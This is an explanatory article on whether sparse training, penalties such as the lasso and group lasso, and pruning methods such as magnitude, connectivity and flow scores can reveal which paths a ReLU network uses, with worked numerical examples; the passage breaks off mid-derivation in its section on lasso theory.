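# Can sparse training reveal which paths a neural network uses?

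## What it means for a network to use a path

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small arithmetic units joined by weighted connections. In most networks, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so nobody can point to the route by which a given input affects a given output. Sparse training pushes most of the connection weights to exactly zero while the network learns. Pruning removes the parts that are no longer needed. Researchers hope to read the remaining connections like a wiring diagram and see how the network gets from input to output. Whether the diagram is right depends on what it is meant to show, which could be at least three different things.

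### A small network and its paths

In a feed-forward network, numbers move in one direction, from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to the outputs. Each unit in a hidden layer, called a neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, usually adds a constant (its bias), and puts the sum through a fixed function. Here that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the training loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. An ordinary loss has no term that favors tidy arrangements of weights, so training can settle on any arrangement that gives good answers.

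Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = 3h₁ + h₂

For the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, the first neuron receives 3 and outputs 3, while the second receives −1 and outputs 0. The network's output is 9.

The output of 9 is also the sum of the contributions from the network's paths. A path is a chain of connections from one input to one output through one neuron in each hidden layer, and this network has four. If the hidden neuron on a path is on, the path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along it. The path from x₁ through h₁ contributes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, and the path from x₂ through h₁ contributes 1 × (−1) × 3 = −3. The two paths through h₂ contribute 0 because h₂ is off, so the total is 9. For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, h₁ is off and h₂ is on, and the two paths through h₂ contribute −1 and 3, for an output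 of 2.

This works because a ReLU behaves like a switch. Once it is settled which neurons are on, only multiplication and addition remain, and multiplying out the brackets leaves one term per path. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021), in *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality*, write this out for any depth. A path's *activity* A(x, p) is the product of the on/off states (1 or 0) of its neurons, and its *value* v(p) is the product of its weights. The output is then

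y(x) = Σₚ (input where p starts) × A(x, p) × v(p)

A path is inactive if any neuron on it is off. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives an example with two hidden layers of three neurons each. When one neuron in the second layer is off and all the others are on, six of the nine chains through the hidden neurons are active. To account for biases, *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) also gives each path a constant, equal to the bias of its first neuron times the weights that follow.

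The weights also determine which hidden units are on, so the output can depend on a connection in an inactive path. For the first input, h₂ was off and the path from x₁ through h₂ contributed zero. Deleting the connection from x₁ to h₂ gives h₂ an input of +1, which turns it on and raises the output from 9 to 10. The sum over paths accounts exactly for the arithmetic on one input, but it doesn't show what kept the other paths inactive.

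### Why a dense network gives no readable answer

A dense network is one trained without pressure towards zero weights, so nearly all its weights are nonzero. Lakshminarayanan and Singh count the paths to a single output as the number of inputs times w^(d−1), where d is the number of layers of weights and w is the number of neurons in each hidden layer. For example, a small classifier of handwritten digits with 784 input pixels, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and ten outputs has 26,432 weights (excluding biases) and just over eight million paths. Each pixel is connected to each output by 1,024 paths.

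So asking whether a given pixel affects a given digit is useless, because the answer is the same for every pair. Ranking the paths by size is of limited help, since large positive and negative contributions can cancel, as 12 and −3 partly did above. The set of active paths also changes from image to image. In many trained networks, a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, so even a short list of paths may pass through neurons that nobody can label with a single concept. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them.

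Deleting weights reduces the number of paths much faster than the number of weights. If each weight in the digit classifier independently had a 1 in 20 chance of surviving, a path with three weights would have a 1 in 8,000 chance. About 1,300 weights and 1,000 paths would remain. Real pruning is not random, and the surviving weights tend to share neurons, so more paths stay intact than in this estimate, but paths still disappear faster than weights.

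Sparse training is attractive because it might make networks easier to interpret. Oskar Allerbo's thesis uses penalties from the L1 family, known in statistics as the lasso, to eliminate redundant parameters and leave "clean-cut, interpretable network architectures". An L1 penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the absolute size of the weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with a similar aim but a different method. These models have many more neurons than usual, each with only a few dozen connections. According to the technical paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), the researchers zeroed all but the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. They did this instead of using an L1 penalty or a group penalty, which pushes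 a whole set of weights to zero together.

However, having fewer connections does not necessarily make a network easier to understand. If a network keeps its neurons and loses most of its weights, each remaining weight may have to do more jobs. Studies of image classifiers offer only weak evidence that pruning helps. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, counted the neurons in a standard image network that matched a concept people recognise. The count stayed the same until more than 90 per cent of the weights were gone, so pruning did not make the network more readable. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, repeatedly deleted the smallest weights of four vision networks and checked whether heatmaps of the influential pixels still fell on the object. Accuracy and heatmaps both improved in two of the networks,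 at 15 and about 26 per cent sparsity, but the general trend was downward. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.092 between the share of weights removed and an interpretability score, but networks with an accuracy of 0.1 per cent could also score well, so the score is suspect.

These findings are only weak evidence against the hope that sparse training can reveal which paths a network uses. The networks were made sparse by pruning, without an L1 or group penalty, and the measures concern single neurons and heatmaps. A path could be easy to trace even if the neurons on it are hard to name. But the findings do show that a network with few weights isn't necessarily understandable.

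### Existing and mattering

Pruning means deleting weights or neurons, during training or after it. Connectivity pruning deletes only those that lie on no unbroken path from an input to an output, such as a neuron that receives signals but sends none. It keeps every connection that could help carry a signal, but doesn't measure how much each one matters. Flow scores are one attempt to estimate this from the weights alone, ranking paths and weights by the products of absolute weights along the paths.

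A more direct test is to switch off part of the network and see what changes, which is called ablation. Most researchers who use it apply it to circuits. A circuit is the small part of a network said to carry out one behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it as a piece of the network's graph that contains at least one path from inputs to outputs. A circuit is *sufficient* if it reproduces the behaviour with the rest of the network ablated, and *necessary* if ablating it ruins the behaviour. The test for necessity needs a control, since removing any large part of a network does damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares the drop in accuracy from ablating the circuit with the drop from ablating a random set of parts of the same number and type.

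Switching off an activation can mean setting it to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over many inputs (mean ablation). Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on every input. Mean ablation changes nothing, because the average is also 5. Zero ablation shifts the inputs to downstream neurons by five times the neuron's outgoing weights, which may wreck the output. The network depends on this constant value, even though the neuron carries no information about the input.

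*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from ablation. Ablation *deletes* information that later layers needed, and it may also *spoof* those layers by inserting a value that wrongly signals some other input or that never occurred in training. To estimate how much of the damage is spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least harm. They tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation, so most of the component's apparent importance under either method came from the inserted value.

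Even when a network's workings are known, which connections count as part of a circuit can depend on the ablation method, so a claim that a path matters is incomplete without that method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives an example from a network compiled directly from a written program. One connection in this network carries only the positions of words. It is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero, but not under resample ablation, which replaces the activation with one from another input, because the positions are the same in both inputs.

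Sparse networks show the gap between existing and mattering very plainly. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ablated single nonzero weights in two sparse language models, one of them from Gao and colleagues, and in two dense ones. In all four, the change in loss ran from above 10⁻³ down to below 10⁻⁶, where it vanishes into measurement noise. Some of the surviving connections, in other words, are on the diagram and do next to nothing. The same experiment bears on clarity. For about 15 and 10 per cent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, a short rule reliably predicted the text on which the weight mattered, against 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in the dense models. Sparsity helped a great deal, and most of the surviving weights still had no such rule. (The rules say when a weight matters, not what it computes.)

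### Three things a recovered path might match

If sparse training and pruning produce a clean set of paths, those paths might match the structure of the task, meaning which inputs determine the answer and in what combination. They might match how the sparse network itself computes its outputs. Or they might match how a dense network trained on the same task computes its outputs, which is what someone needs to know to learn about the networks people deploy.

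A tiny task keeps these apart. Let the job be to output the larger of two numbers, neither of them negative. Here is a sparse network that does it, with one of its possible connections missing, followed by a dense one:

sparse: y = ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

dense: y = ½ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ½ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both networks always output the larger of two numbers. The sparse network takes the second number and adds the amount, if any, by which the first exceeds it. The dense network takes the average of the two numbers and adds half the difference between them. For the inputs 3 and 1, each network outputs 3, which is the sum of the contributions from its active paths. The sparse network has three active paths, contributing 1, 3 and −1, and the dense network has four, contributing 1.5, 0.5, 1.5 and −0.5.

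A researcher studying the sparse network might report that it takes the first number and adds any amount by which the second exceeds it. This is a correct way to do the task, but it isn't how the sparse network does it. The report describes the mirror image, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which has the same outputs on every permitted input, so checking the report against the task would not expose the mistake. A correct report on the sparse network also wouldn't carry over to the dense one, even though both contain a neuron with the same incoming weights, ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Zero-ablating that neuron on the inputs 3 and 1 reduces the sparse network's output to 1 and the dense network's to 2.

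The freedom in this example is general, and some of it is harmless. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes two changes that leave a network's function the same: reordering the neurons in a layer, and multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Neither change alters the product of weights along any path, though rescaling makes the size of a single weight poor evidence of its importance. Other changes alter the paths themselves. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the identity ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). The left side is a network with two hidden layers and one path, while the right side has one hidden layer and two paths. Because the two networks compute the same function, input–output data cannot distinguish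 them.

Looking inside the network only partly removes that ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). They then tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. The task is so simple that many fragments can compute it, and the number of valid explanations fell when the researchers trained one network on several logic gates at once. Still, a circuit that is sufficient to compute the function is not necessarily the one the network relies on. Evidence about the sparse network's mechanism therefore has to include the effect of ablating the supposed paths in the intact network.

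Evidence about which paths a sparse network uses applies to a dense network only if something links the two, since they may solve the same task in different ways. Gao and colleagues treat explaining an existing dense network as a separate problem. They train a sparse model alongside it, together with learned maps, called "bridges", that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. They call the results preliminary.

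## How penalties and pruning pick out paths

The usual way to make a sparse network is to train it with a penalty on the weights, delete the weights the penalty has made small, then train the rest without the penalty. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) traces pruning back to the late 1980s, when networks had tens to hundreds of weights and researchers described the pruned ones as easier to interpret. The survey leaves open whether pruning also makes networks with millions of weights easier to interpret.

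### Why an L1 penalty produces zeros

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples. Training with a penalty minimises

average loss + λ × R(w)

where R(w) is the penalty and the number λ sets its strength. For an L1 penalty, R(w) is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Weight decay, a more common choice, uses the sum of their squares.

Suppose the loss without a penalty varies with a single weight w as ½(w − a)², which is lowest at w = a, and that λ is 0.5. If a is 2, the L1 penalty moves the best value of w to 1.5, and weight decay moves it to 1. If a is 0.3, L1 moves it to exactly 0, while weight decay moves it to 0.15.

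The two penalties act differently because their slopes differ near zero. The slope of the squared penalty is 2λw, which shrinks to zero with the weight, so even a tiny benefit to the loss is enough to keep the weight from reaching zero. The slope of the L1 penalty is λ however small the weight gets, so a weight stays at zero unless moving it would lower the loss at a rate above λ. L1 also shrinks the weights that survive (2 became 1.5 above), so researchers usually finish with some training without the penalty.

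Plain gradient descent doesn't produce the exact zeros by itself, because it changes a weight at every step by the learning rate α times the slope and can step past zero. Suppose αλ is 0.05 and the loss doesn't depend on a certain weight, which is currently 0.03. The next step takes it to −0.02, the one after that takes it back to 0.03, and it keeps alternating between the two. In one experiment in *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks*, Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues (2016) dealt with this by setting every weight below 0.001 in absolute value to zero after training.

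Allerbo and Jörnsten (2021), in *Non-linear, Sparse Dimensionality Reduction via Path Lasso Penalized Autoencoders*, use a proximal step instead. They take a gradient step on the loss alone and then apply a correction for the penalty. For L1 the correction is soft-thresholding:

w ← sign(w) × max(|w| − αλ, 0)

With αλ at 0.05, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.25. A weight of 0.03 becomes 0, because subtracting 0.05 would carry it past zero. Weight decay of the same strength would multiply the weight by 0.9 at each step, so 0.03 would shrink to 0.027, then 0.0243, but never reach zero.

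### Penalties on whole neurons

An L1 penalty charges for each weight separately. A neuron drops out of the network only if all its incoming weights or all its outgoing weights reach zero, and Scardapane and colleagues object that an L1 penalty does not actively pursue this. Two networks with equally many zeros can differ a lot in how many neurons they still use. Their remedy is a group penalty, known in statistics as the group lasso:

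R(w) = Σ_g √|g| × ‖g‖₂

Each group g contains all the weights leaving one neuron, |g| is the number of weights in it, and ‖g‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Inputs count as neurons, so driving an input's group to zero removes that input. Each bias is its own group, and for these groups the formula reduces to plain L1.

The factor √|g| evens out the penalty per weight between wide and narrow layers. A neuron with 100 outgoing weights of 0.1 has a norm of 1, and a neuron with four such weights has a norm of 0.2. Without the factor, the penalty per weight would be 0.01 for the first neuron and 0.05 for the second. The factor makes it 0.1 for both.

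The proximal step for a group shrinks all its weights by the same factor. If the step takes 0.1 off the norm, outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.4 (norm 0.5) become 0.24 and 0.32, while outgoing weights of 0.03 and 0.04 (norm 0.05) both become zero. Within a surviving group, the penalty behaves much like weight decay. Its slope for one weight is proportional to that weight divided by the group's norm, so it approaches zero as the weight shrinks. A surviving neuron can therefore keep many tiny connections.

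For that reason Scardapane and colleagues add the L1 term back in. The result is the sparse group lasso, and the full quantity to minimise is

average loss + λ Σ|w| + λ Σ_g √|g| × ‖g‖₂

They found that one value of λ worked well for both terms. Other versions weight the two terms differently. In *Interpretability and Explainability*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) describe Feng and Simon's "sparse-input" networks, where a number between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the L1 and group terms. That penalty applies only to the weights leaving the inputs, and the later layers get weight decay.

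On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Scardapane and colleagues trained networks with 800 hidden neurons in three layers and averaged the results over 25 runs. Weight decay followed by a threshold left 654 hidden neurons in use, L1 left 243, and the sparse group lasso left 146. Test accuracy was 98 per cent with weight decay and 97 per cent with the other two. The sparse group lasso also dropped about 200 of the 784 input pixels, against about 126 for L1, and the dropped pixels lay mostly in the blank margins of the images. Dropping those pixels was correct but easy, since a pixel that is always blank carries no information.

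### A penalty on paths

Neither penalty so far acts on paths as such. Allerbo and Jörnsten's path lasso does. It takes two layers that are not next to each other, such as the inputs and the outputs, and treats all the paths between one unit in the first and one unit in the second as a single group. The penalty for input i and output j is

√( Σ (product of the weights along the path)² )

with the sum running over every path from i to j. Nobody has to list the paths to compute it. Squaring every weight, multiplying the weight matrices of the successive layers and taking square roots gives the penalties for all pairs at once. The penalty for a pair is zero only if every path between the two units has a broken link somewhere.

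Shrinking a path is awkward because its weights also belong to many other paths. After each shrinking step, Allerbo and Jörnsten have to find new weights that reproduce the reduced path values. They sum over the paths in each group, which leaves one equation per pair of units instead of one per path. Unless the hidden layers are very narrow, many sets of weights satisfy these equations, and the algorithm searches for a solution close to the current weights. The path lasso therefore directly determines whether an input still reaches an output, but the hidden neurons that carry the signal depend on the starting weights and the matrix factorisation.

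Allerbo and Jörnsten tested the method on autoencoders, networks that reproduce their input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. In one test they compressed noisy four-dimensional data into two numbers and allowed only four of the eight possible links between inputs and middle units. The path lasso network recovered 89 per cent of the variance, and a network with an ordinary L1 penalty recovered 58 per cent. On newsgroup posts described by 100 words, with two middle units and about ten links, the path lasso network recovered 13 per cent and the L1 network 1.5 per cent, and the L1 network used only one of the middle units. The path lasso networks also had an extra penalty that spread the links evenly over the middle units, which may explain part of the gap.

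### When the penalty is too weak

Pruning ranks the weights or neurons and deletes the lowest-ranked ones. If the penalty hasn't already separated the important ones from the unimportant, the ranking is close to random. Bernaerts, Berens and Kobak (2020) ran into this problem in *Sparse bottleneck neural networks for exploratory non-linear visualization of Patch-seq data*. Patch-seq is a laboratory technique that measures gene activity and electrical behaviour in the same nerve cell. The researchers trained a network to predict the electrical behaviour of 1,213 mouse cells from the activity of 1,000 genes, with a group penalty on the weights leaving each gene. They then kept the 25 genes whose weight groups had the largest norms, deleted the rest and continued training without the penalty.

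With a penalty strength of 0.0001, all the genes had norms of similar size, so the choice of 25 was arbitrary, and the pruned network predicted badly. With strengths between 0.01 and 1, the norms fell steeply after the leading genes, and the selected genes and the accuracy were similar across strengths. The penalty also took time to have an effect during training. Accuracy rose for about ten passes through the data, dropped sharply over the next ten or so, even on the training cells, and then slowly recovered. Stopping early would mean pruning a network that the penalty had barely affected.

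A strong enough penalty made the selection better than arbitrary, but different runs still selected different genes. Bernaerts and colleagues trained the network from ten random starting points at the best penalty strength. When the network had a middle layer of two units, only two genes were selected in every run, and any two runs shared 13 of their 25 genes on average. With a middle layer of 64 units, 16 genes were selected in every run. The researchers attributed the variation to sparsity and to correlations between genes, since a network can use either of two genes that rise and fall together. Correlated inputs are also a central difficulty in the theory of when a penalty recovers the right answer. Retraining from a few different starting points is an easy way for users of the method to see which parts of the wiring are stable.

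### Limiting the number of weights directly

Gao and colleagues train their weight-sparse language models with a hard limit instead of a penalty. After each step, they keep only the largest weights, retaining the same fraction in every matrix. That fraction falls gradually from 100 per cent to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also compute gradients for the deleted weights, so a weight can return if its next update makes it large enough. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the limit as an L0 constraint, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights.

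An L1 penalty sets how strongly training pushes weights toward zero, and the number of nonzero weights depends on the result. A hard limit sets that number directly. It doesn't shrink the remaining weights, and the zeros are exact from the start. But every matrix has to fill its quota of nonzero weights, even if the task needs fewer connections there. This may be one reason why Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim find that ablating some of the remaining weights in such models has almost no effect. An L1 penalty would push a weight to zero if it had no effect on the loss. Results from the two kinds of training are therefore not interchangeable, even at the same sparsity.

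### Three ways to prune the same network

Once training is over, the remaining question is what to delete. Here is a small network with three inputs, three hidden neurons and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(0.5x₂ + 0.02x₃)

h₃ = ReLU(0.9x₃)

y = 1.5h₁ − h₂ + 0h₃

The flow of a path is the product of the absolute weights along it. The path from x₁ through h₁ has a flow of 2 × 1.5 = 3.0, and the path from x₂ through h₁ has a flow of 1.5. The two paths through h₂ have flows of 0.5 and 0.02. The path through h₃ has a flow of 0 because it ends in a zero weight. The flow score of a weight is the sum of the flows of all the paths that contain it.

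| Weight | Value | Magnitude pruning at 0.6 | Connectivity pruning | Flow score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to h₁ | 2.0 | keeps | keeps | 3.0 |
| x₂ to h₁ | −1.0 | keeps | keeps | 1.5 |
| h₁ to y | 1.5 | keeps | keeps | 4.5 |
| x₂ to h₂ | 0.5 | deletes | keeps | 0.5 |
| x₃ to h₂ | 0.02 | deletes | keeps | 0.02 |
| h₂ to y | −1.0 | keeps | keeps | 0.52 |
| x₃ to h₃ | 0.9 | keeps | deletes | 0 |

Magnitude pruning deletes every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, it keeps the 0.9 weight into h₃, which can't affect the output, and deletes the 0.5 weight from x₂ to h₂, which can. For inputs of 1, 1 and 1, the output rises from 0.98 to 1.5. Only three of the five remaining weights lie on an unbroken path from input to output, because the weight into h₃ never did and h₂ no longer receives any input to pass to y.

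Connectivity pruning finds such leftovers with two sweeps. A forward sweep marks every neuron that some input can reach through nonzero weights, and a backward sweep marks every neuron that can reach some output through them. Pruning then removes any neuron without both marks, along with its weights. In the original network, this removes h₃ and its weight of 0.9 without changing the output on any input. It keeps the other six weights, so x₃ still counts as connected to y through the weight of 0.02.

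Pruning can leave dead ends, which are weights that remain in the network but no longer lie on any path from input to output. Vysogorets and Kempe (2021), in *Connectivity Matters*, therefore distinguish *direct* sparsity, the share of weights that pruning has deleted, from *effective* sparsity, which also counts the dead ends. In their illustration, deleting 11 of 21 connections leaves ten, of which five are dead ends. When they deleted 99 per cent of the weights of a small digit classifier at random, about nine in ten of the remaining weights were dead ends, so a wiring diagram that included them would consist mostly of connections that do nothing.

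Biases complicate the check a little, because a neuron that has lost all its inputs may still have a positive bias. It then sends the same constant to the next layer on every example, so deleting it changes the output unless that constant is added to the next layer's biases.

Flow scores rank the connections that connectivity pruning keeps. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, define the total flow of a network as

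F = 1ᵀ |W_L| … |W₂| |W₁| 1

where |W₁| to |W_L| are the weight matrices with all minus signs removed and 1 is a column of ones. F adds up the flows of all the paths, and comes to 5.02 in the example. The score of a single weight is w × ∂F/∂w, or in words:

(flow from the inputs to where the weight starts) × |w| × (flow from where the weight ends to the outputs)

One forward and one backward pass through the network give all the scores, however many paths there are. Vysogorets and Kempe use the same calculation to find dead ends, because a weight has a score of zero exactly when it lies on no unbroken path.

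With a cutoff of 0.1, flow pruning removes the weights 0.9 and 0.02 and keeps the rest. This disconnects x₃ and changes the output for inputs of 1, 1 and 1 from 0.98 to 1.00. Whether the network "uses" x₃ therefore depends on the cutoff, and nothing in the network determines what the cutoff should be.

### What a flow score guarantees

There is a theorem behind the practice of deleting weights with low scores. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, prove that for any set of deleted weights and any input,

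change in output ≤ (sum of the deleted weights' flow scores) × max(1, largest absolute input)

Deleting the 0.02 weight can therefore change the output by at most 0.02 as long as no input exceeds 1, and in the example above it changed the output by exactly 0.02. The bound also holds when deleting a weight switches a neuron on. In the first network of the previous section, deleting the connection from x₁ to h₂ switched a neuron on and raised the output by 1, which is within the bound of 2 for that deletion.

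The score is an upper limit on a weight's effect, so a weight with a low score can't matter much, but the real effect of a weight with a high score may be far smaller than the limit. This is a problem for claims that the network uses a certain path, because they rely on high scores.

Tanaka and colleagues devised the score to prune networks before training, not to explain trained ones. They wanted to prune without looking at any data and still have a network that could learn. Their main concern was "layer-collapse", in which pruning empties an entire layer. They prove that in a simple network without biases the scores in every layer add up to the same total, as they do in the example (5.02 in both layers). The average score is therefore lower in a layer with more weights, and doing all the pruning at once can wipe out the largest layer. Their algorithm prunes in 100 small rounds and recomputes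 the scores after each, so the weights left in a thinned layer rise in rank. The same difference in average scores distorts the results when someone ranks weights across layers to find the important ones. Ranking complete paths avoids this, since each path crosses every layer once.

Good accuracy after pruning is also weak evidence that the surviving paths are special. Vysogorets and Kempe compared several methods for pruning before training with random pruning that removed the same share of each layer. When the networks kept 1% to 10% of their weights, random pruning did about as well after training, and sometimes better. At more extreme sparsity the results were mixed, and on the small digit classifier two of the methods beat their random counterparts by a wide margin. These networks did all their learning after pruning, so they could learn a solution that used whichever connections remained.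 Pruning after training is different, but a long final stage of retraining makes it more similar.

### Scores that use data

Flow scores depend only on the weights, not on how large the inputs are or how often a neuron is on. If x₃ in the example were typically 100, its path through h₂ would contribute about 2 to the output, more than the path from x₂ through the same neuron. This is one reason to put all inputs on a common scale before training. Bernaerts and colleagues gave every gene the same variance, and Scardapane and colleagues scaled every input to between 0 and 1.

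Gradient-weighted scores depend on the data through the loss. The quantity w × ∂loss/∂w approximates, up to its sign, how much the loss would change if w went to zero. Tanaka and colleagues point out that several well-known methods use variations of this quantity. Skeletonization, one of the earliest pruning methods, uses it with a minus sign, SNIP takes its absolute value, and Taylor-FO takes its square. The flow score has the same form, with the total flow F in place of the loss. Another early method, Optimal Brain Damage, multiplies the square of the weight by a second derivative of the loss. The second derivative is an advantage at the end of training, when the average gradient is close to zero for important and unimportant weights alike.

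The two kinds of score can disagree completely. Suppose x₂ is never positive in the data and x₃ is always 0. Then h₂ never turns on, so the weight from x₂ to h₂ has a gradient score of zero, which reflects how the network behaves on those examples. Its flow score is still 0.5, because that score reflects what the network's connections would permit on other examples.

Activation-weighted scores depend on how much a neuron's activation varies. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) multiplies the variance of a neuron's activation by the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights. A neuron with the same activation on every example scores zero, however large its weights are. This is consistent with mean ablation, which also treats a constant neuron as irrelevant.

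### Rescaling changes the price of a path

Rescaling a neuron's weights leaves the function of a ReLU network unchanged, as the previous section explained, but it can change the weights' L1 norm. In the example, h₂ has incoming weights of 0.5 and 0.02 and an output weight of −1.0, so their L1 norm is 1.52. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the output weight by 10 gives 5, 0.2 and −0.1, which raises the L1 norm to 5.3. Every output stays the same, as do the flows of 0.5 and 0.02.

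Such a change can alter which paths magnitude pruning keeps. With a factor of only 1.25, the weights of h₂ become 0.625, 0.025 and −0.8. The path from x₂ through h₂ now survives the threshold of 0.6 that cut it before, although the network still computes exactly the same function. A diagram made by magnitude pruning therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale inside the network.

Gonon and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-18, a full-sized image classifier. They trained it, deleted 40 per cent of its weights, reset the others to their values from early in training and trained again. Pruning by magnitude and pruning by flow gave similar accuracy. When they randomly rescaled the trained network's neurons before pruning, magnitude pruning picked a different set of weights and the final accuracy fell sharply, while flow pruning picked the same set. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* proves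 a similar result for activation-weighted scores. Rescaling can put neurons in any order if the score is variance alone, but it doesn't change the score if variance is multiplied by the squared outgoing weights.

The rescaling in that experiment was artificial, and ordinary training rarely produces anything as extreme. Under Tanaka and colleagues' conservation law, training without a penalty and with very small steps changes the sum of a neuron's squared incoming weights and the sum of its squared outgoing weights by the same amount. Any initial imbalance between the two sums therefore stays the same. The scaling still affects what the network learns next because, as *Path-conditioned training* (2026) notes, gradient descent acts differently on rescaled copies of a network.

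An L1 penalty on all the weights removes the freedom to rescale neurons. Since rescaling changes the penalty and not the loss, a network trained until it settles must end up with every neuron at the scale that minimises the penalty. At that scale, the absolute incoming weights and the absolute outgoing weights have the same sum. For h₂, the best factor is about 1.39 and the penalty is 1.44, which is twice the square root of the flow through the neuron (0.52). The same formula holds for any hidden neuron without a bias. In a network with one hidden layer, one neuron with a flow of 4 therefore has a penalty of 4, while four neurons with a flow of 1 each have a total penalty of 8. So an L1 penalty favours fewer neurons, though less directly than a group penalty does. This fits the MNIST result, where L1 alone removed more than two-thirds of the hidden neurons.

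A penalty on only the first layer of a ReLU network can shrink without any connections being removed. Halving all the first-layer weights and doubling the output weights of the same neurons halves the penalty and leaves the network's output unchanged. Repeating this brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. The sparse-input networks that Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe avoid this problem because they also apply weight decay to the later layers, which penalizes large weights there.

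### Cancellation hides behind high flow

Rescaling doesn't change flow scores, but they can rank an input highest even when it has no effect on the output. We can extend the example with a fourth input, x₄, and two hidden neurons that both compute ReLU(x₄), with output weights of 2 and −2. Their contributions always cancel, so x₄ doesn't affect the output. Yet each of the two paths has a flow of 2, which gives x₄ the highest total, 4. The totals for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 3, 2 and 0.02.

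Connectivity pruning also keeps both paths, as does magnitude pruning at 0.6. Allerbo and Jörnsten prove that an output cannot respond to an input if no unbroken path joins them. This pair of neurons shows that the converse is false. Ablating one neuron at a time can also mislead. With x₄ at 3, zero-ablating the neuron with the positive output weight lowers the output by 6, but zero-ablating both neurons changes nothing.

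Training with an L1 penalty discourages contributions that cancel each other. Shrinking the 2 and the −2 together lowers the penalty without changing the loss, so exact cancellation should not survive in a network trained for long enough. High flow scores are therefore somewhat more trustworthy after sparse training than in a dense network, where large contributions can offset each other without penalty.

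However, no penalty will remove cancellation that the task needs. For example, the function ReLU(x₄) − ReLU(x₄ − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. When x₄ is above 1, both paths are active, each with a flow of 1, and their contributions grow with x₄ but cancel except for a constant. The flow scores are the same whether the data lie below 1, where changing x₄ changes the output, or above 1, where it doesn't.

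Keeping the signs doesn't solve the problem. Allerbo and Jörnsten multiply the weight matrices with their signs intact to see whether a word raises or lowers a middle unit's value. For the pair with output weights of 2 and −2, the signed total is 0, which is correct. But the total is also 0 for ReLU(x₄) + ReLU(−x₄), which equals the absolute value of x₄ and so depends on x₄ everywhere. The neurons in the cancelling pair are on at the same time, while those in the absolute value are on for opposite signs of x₄. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to run the network on actual inputs and see which neurons are on together.

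## What theory guarantees

Training with a penalty and then pruning always leaves some set of connections, but we can prove that set is correct only if a correct set exists. The theorems therefore assume that the data came from a true model with most of its weights at zero, and they give conditions under which training finds the nonzero ones. Statisticians first derived such conditions for linear regression, where each input has a single weight and there are no hidden neurons.

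### When the lasso picks the wrong input

The lasso is linear regression with an L1 penalty. Call an input relevant if its true weight is not zero. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, prove that, given enough data, one condition decides almost completely whether the lasso can find exactly the relevant inputs. Take an irrelevant input and predict it from the relevant ones by ordinary regression. Flip the sign of each coefficient whose relevant input has a negative true weight, and add up the coefficients. For every irrelevant input, the total must lie strictly between −1 and 1. In symbols,

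|C_IR C_RR⁻¹ sign(β_R)| < 1 in every entry

where C_RR holds the correlations among the relevant inputs, C_IR holds those between irrelevant and relevant inputs, and sign(β_R) lists the signs of the true weights. Zhao and Yu call this the irrepresentable condition, because the relevant inputs must not represent an irrelevant one too well.

Their example has two relevant inputs and a distractor that tracks both:

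y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + noise

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e

Here x₁, x₂ and e are independent and have variance 1. The total for x₃ is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3, so the condition fails. With unlimited data and half the mean squared error as the loss, the lasso gives these weights:

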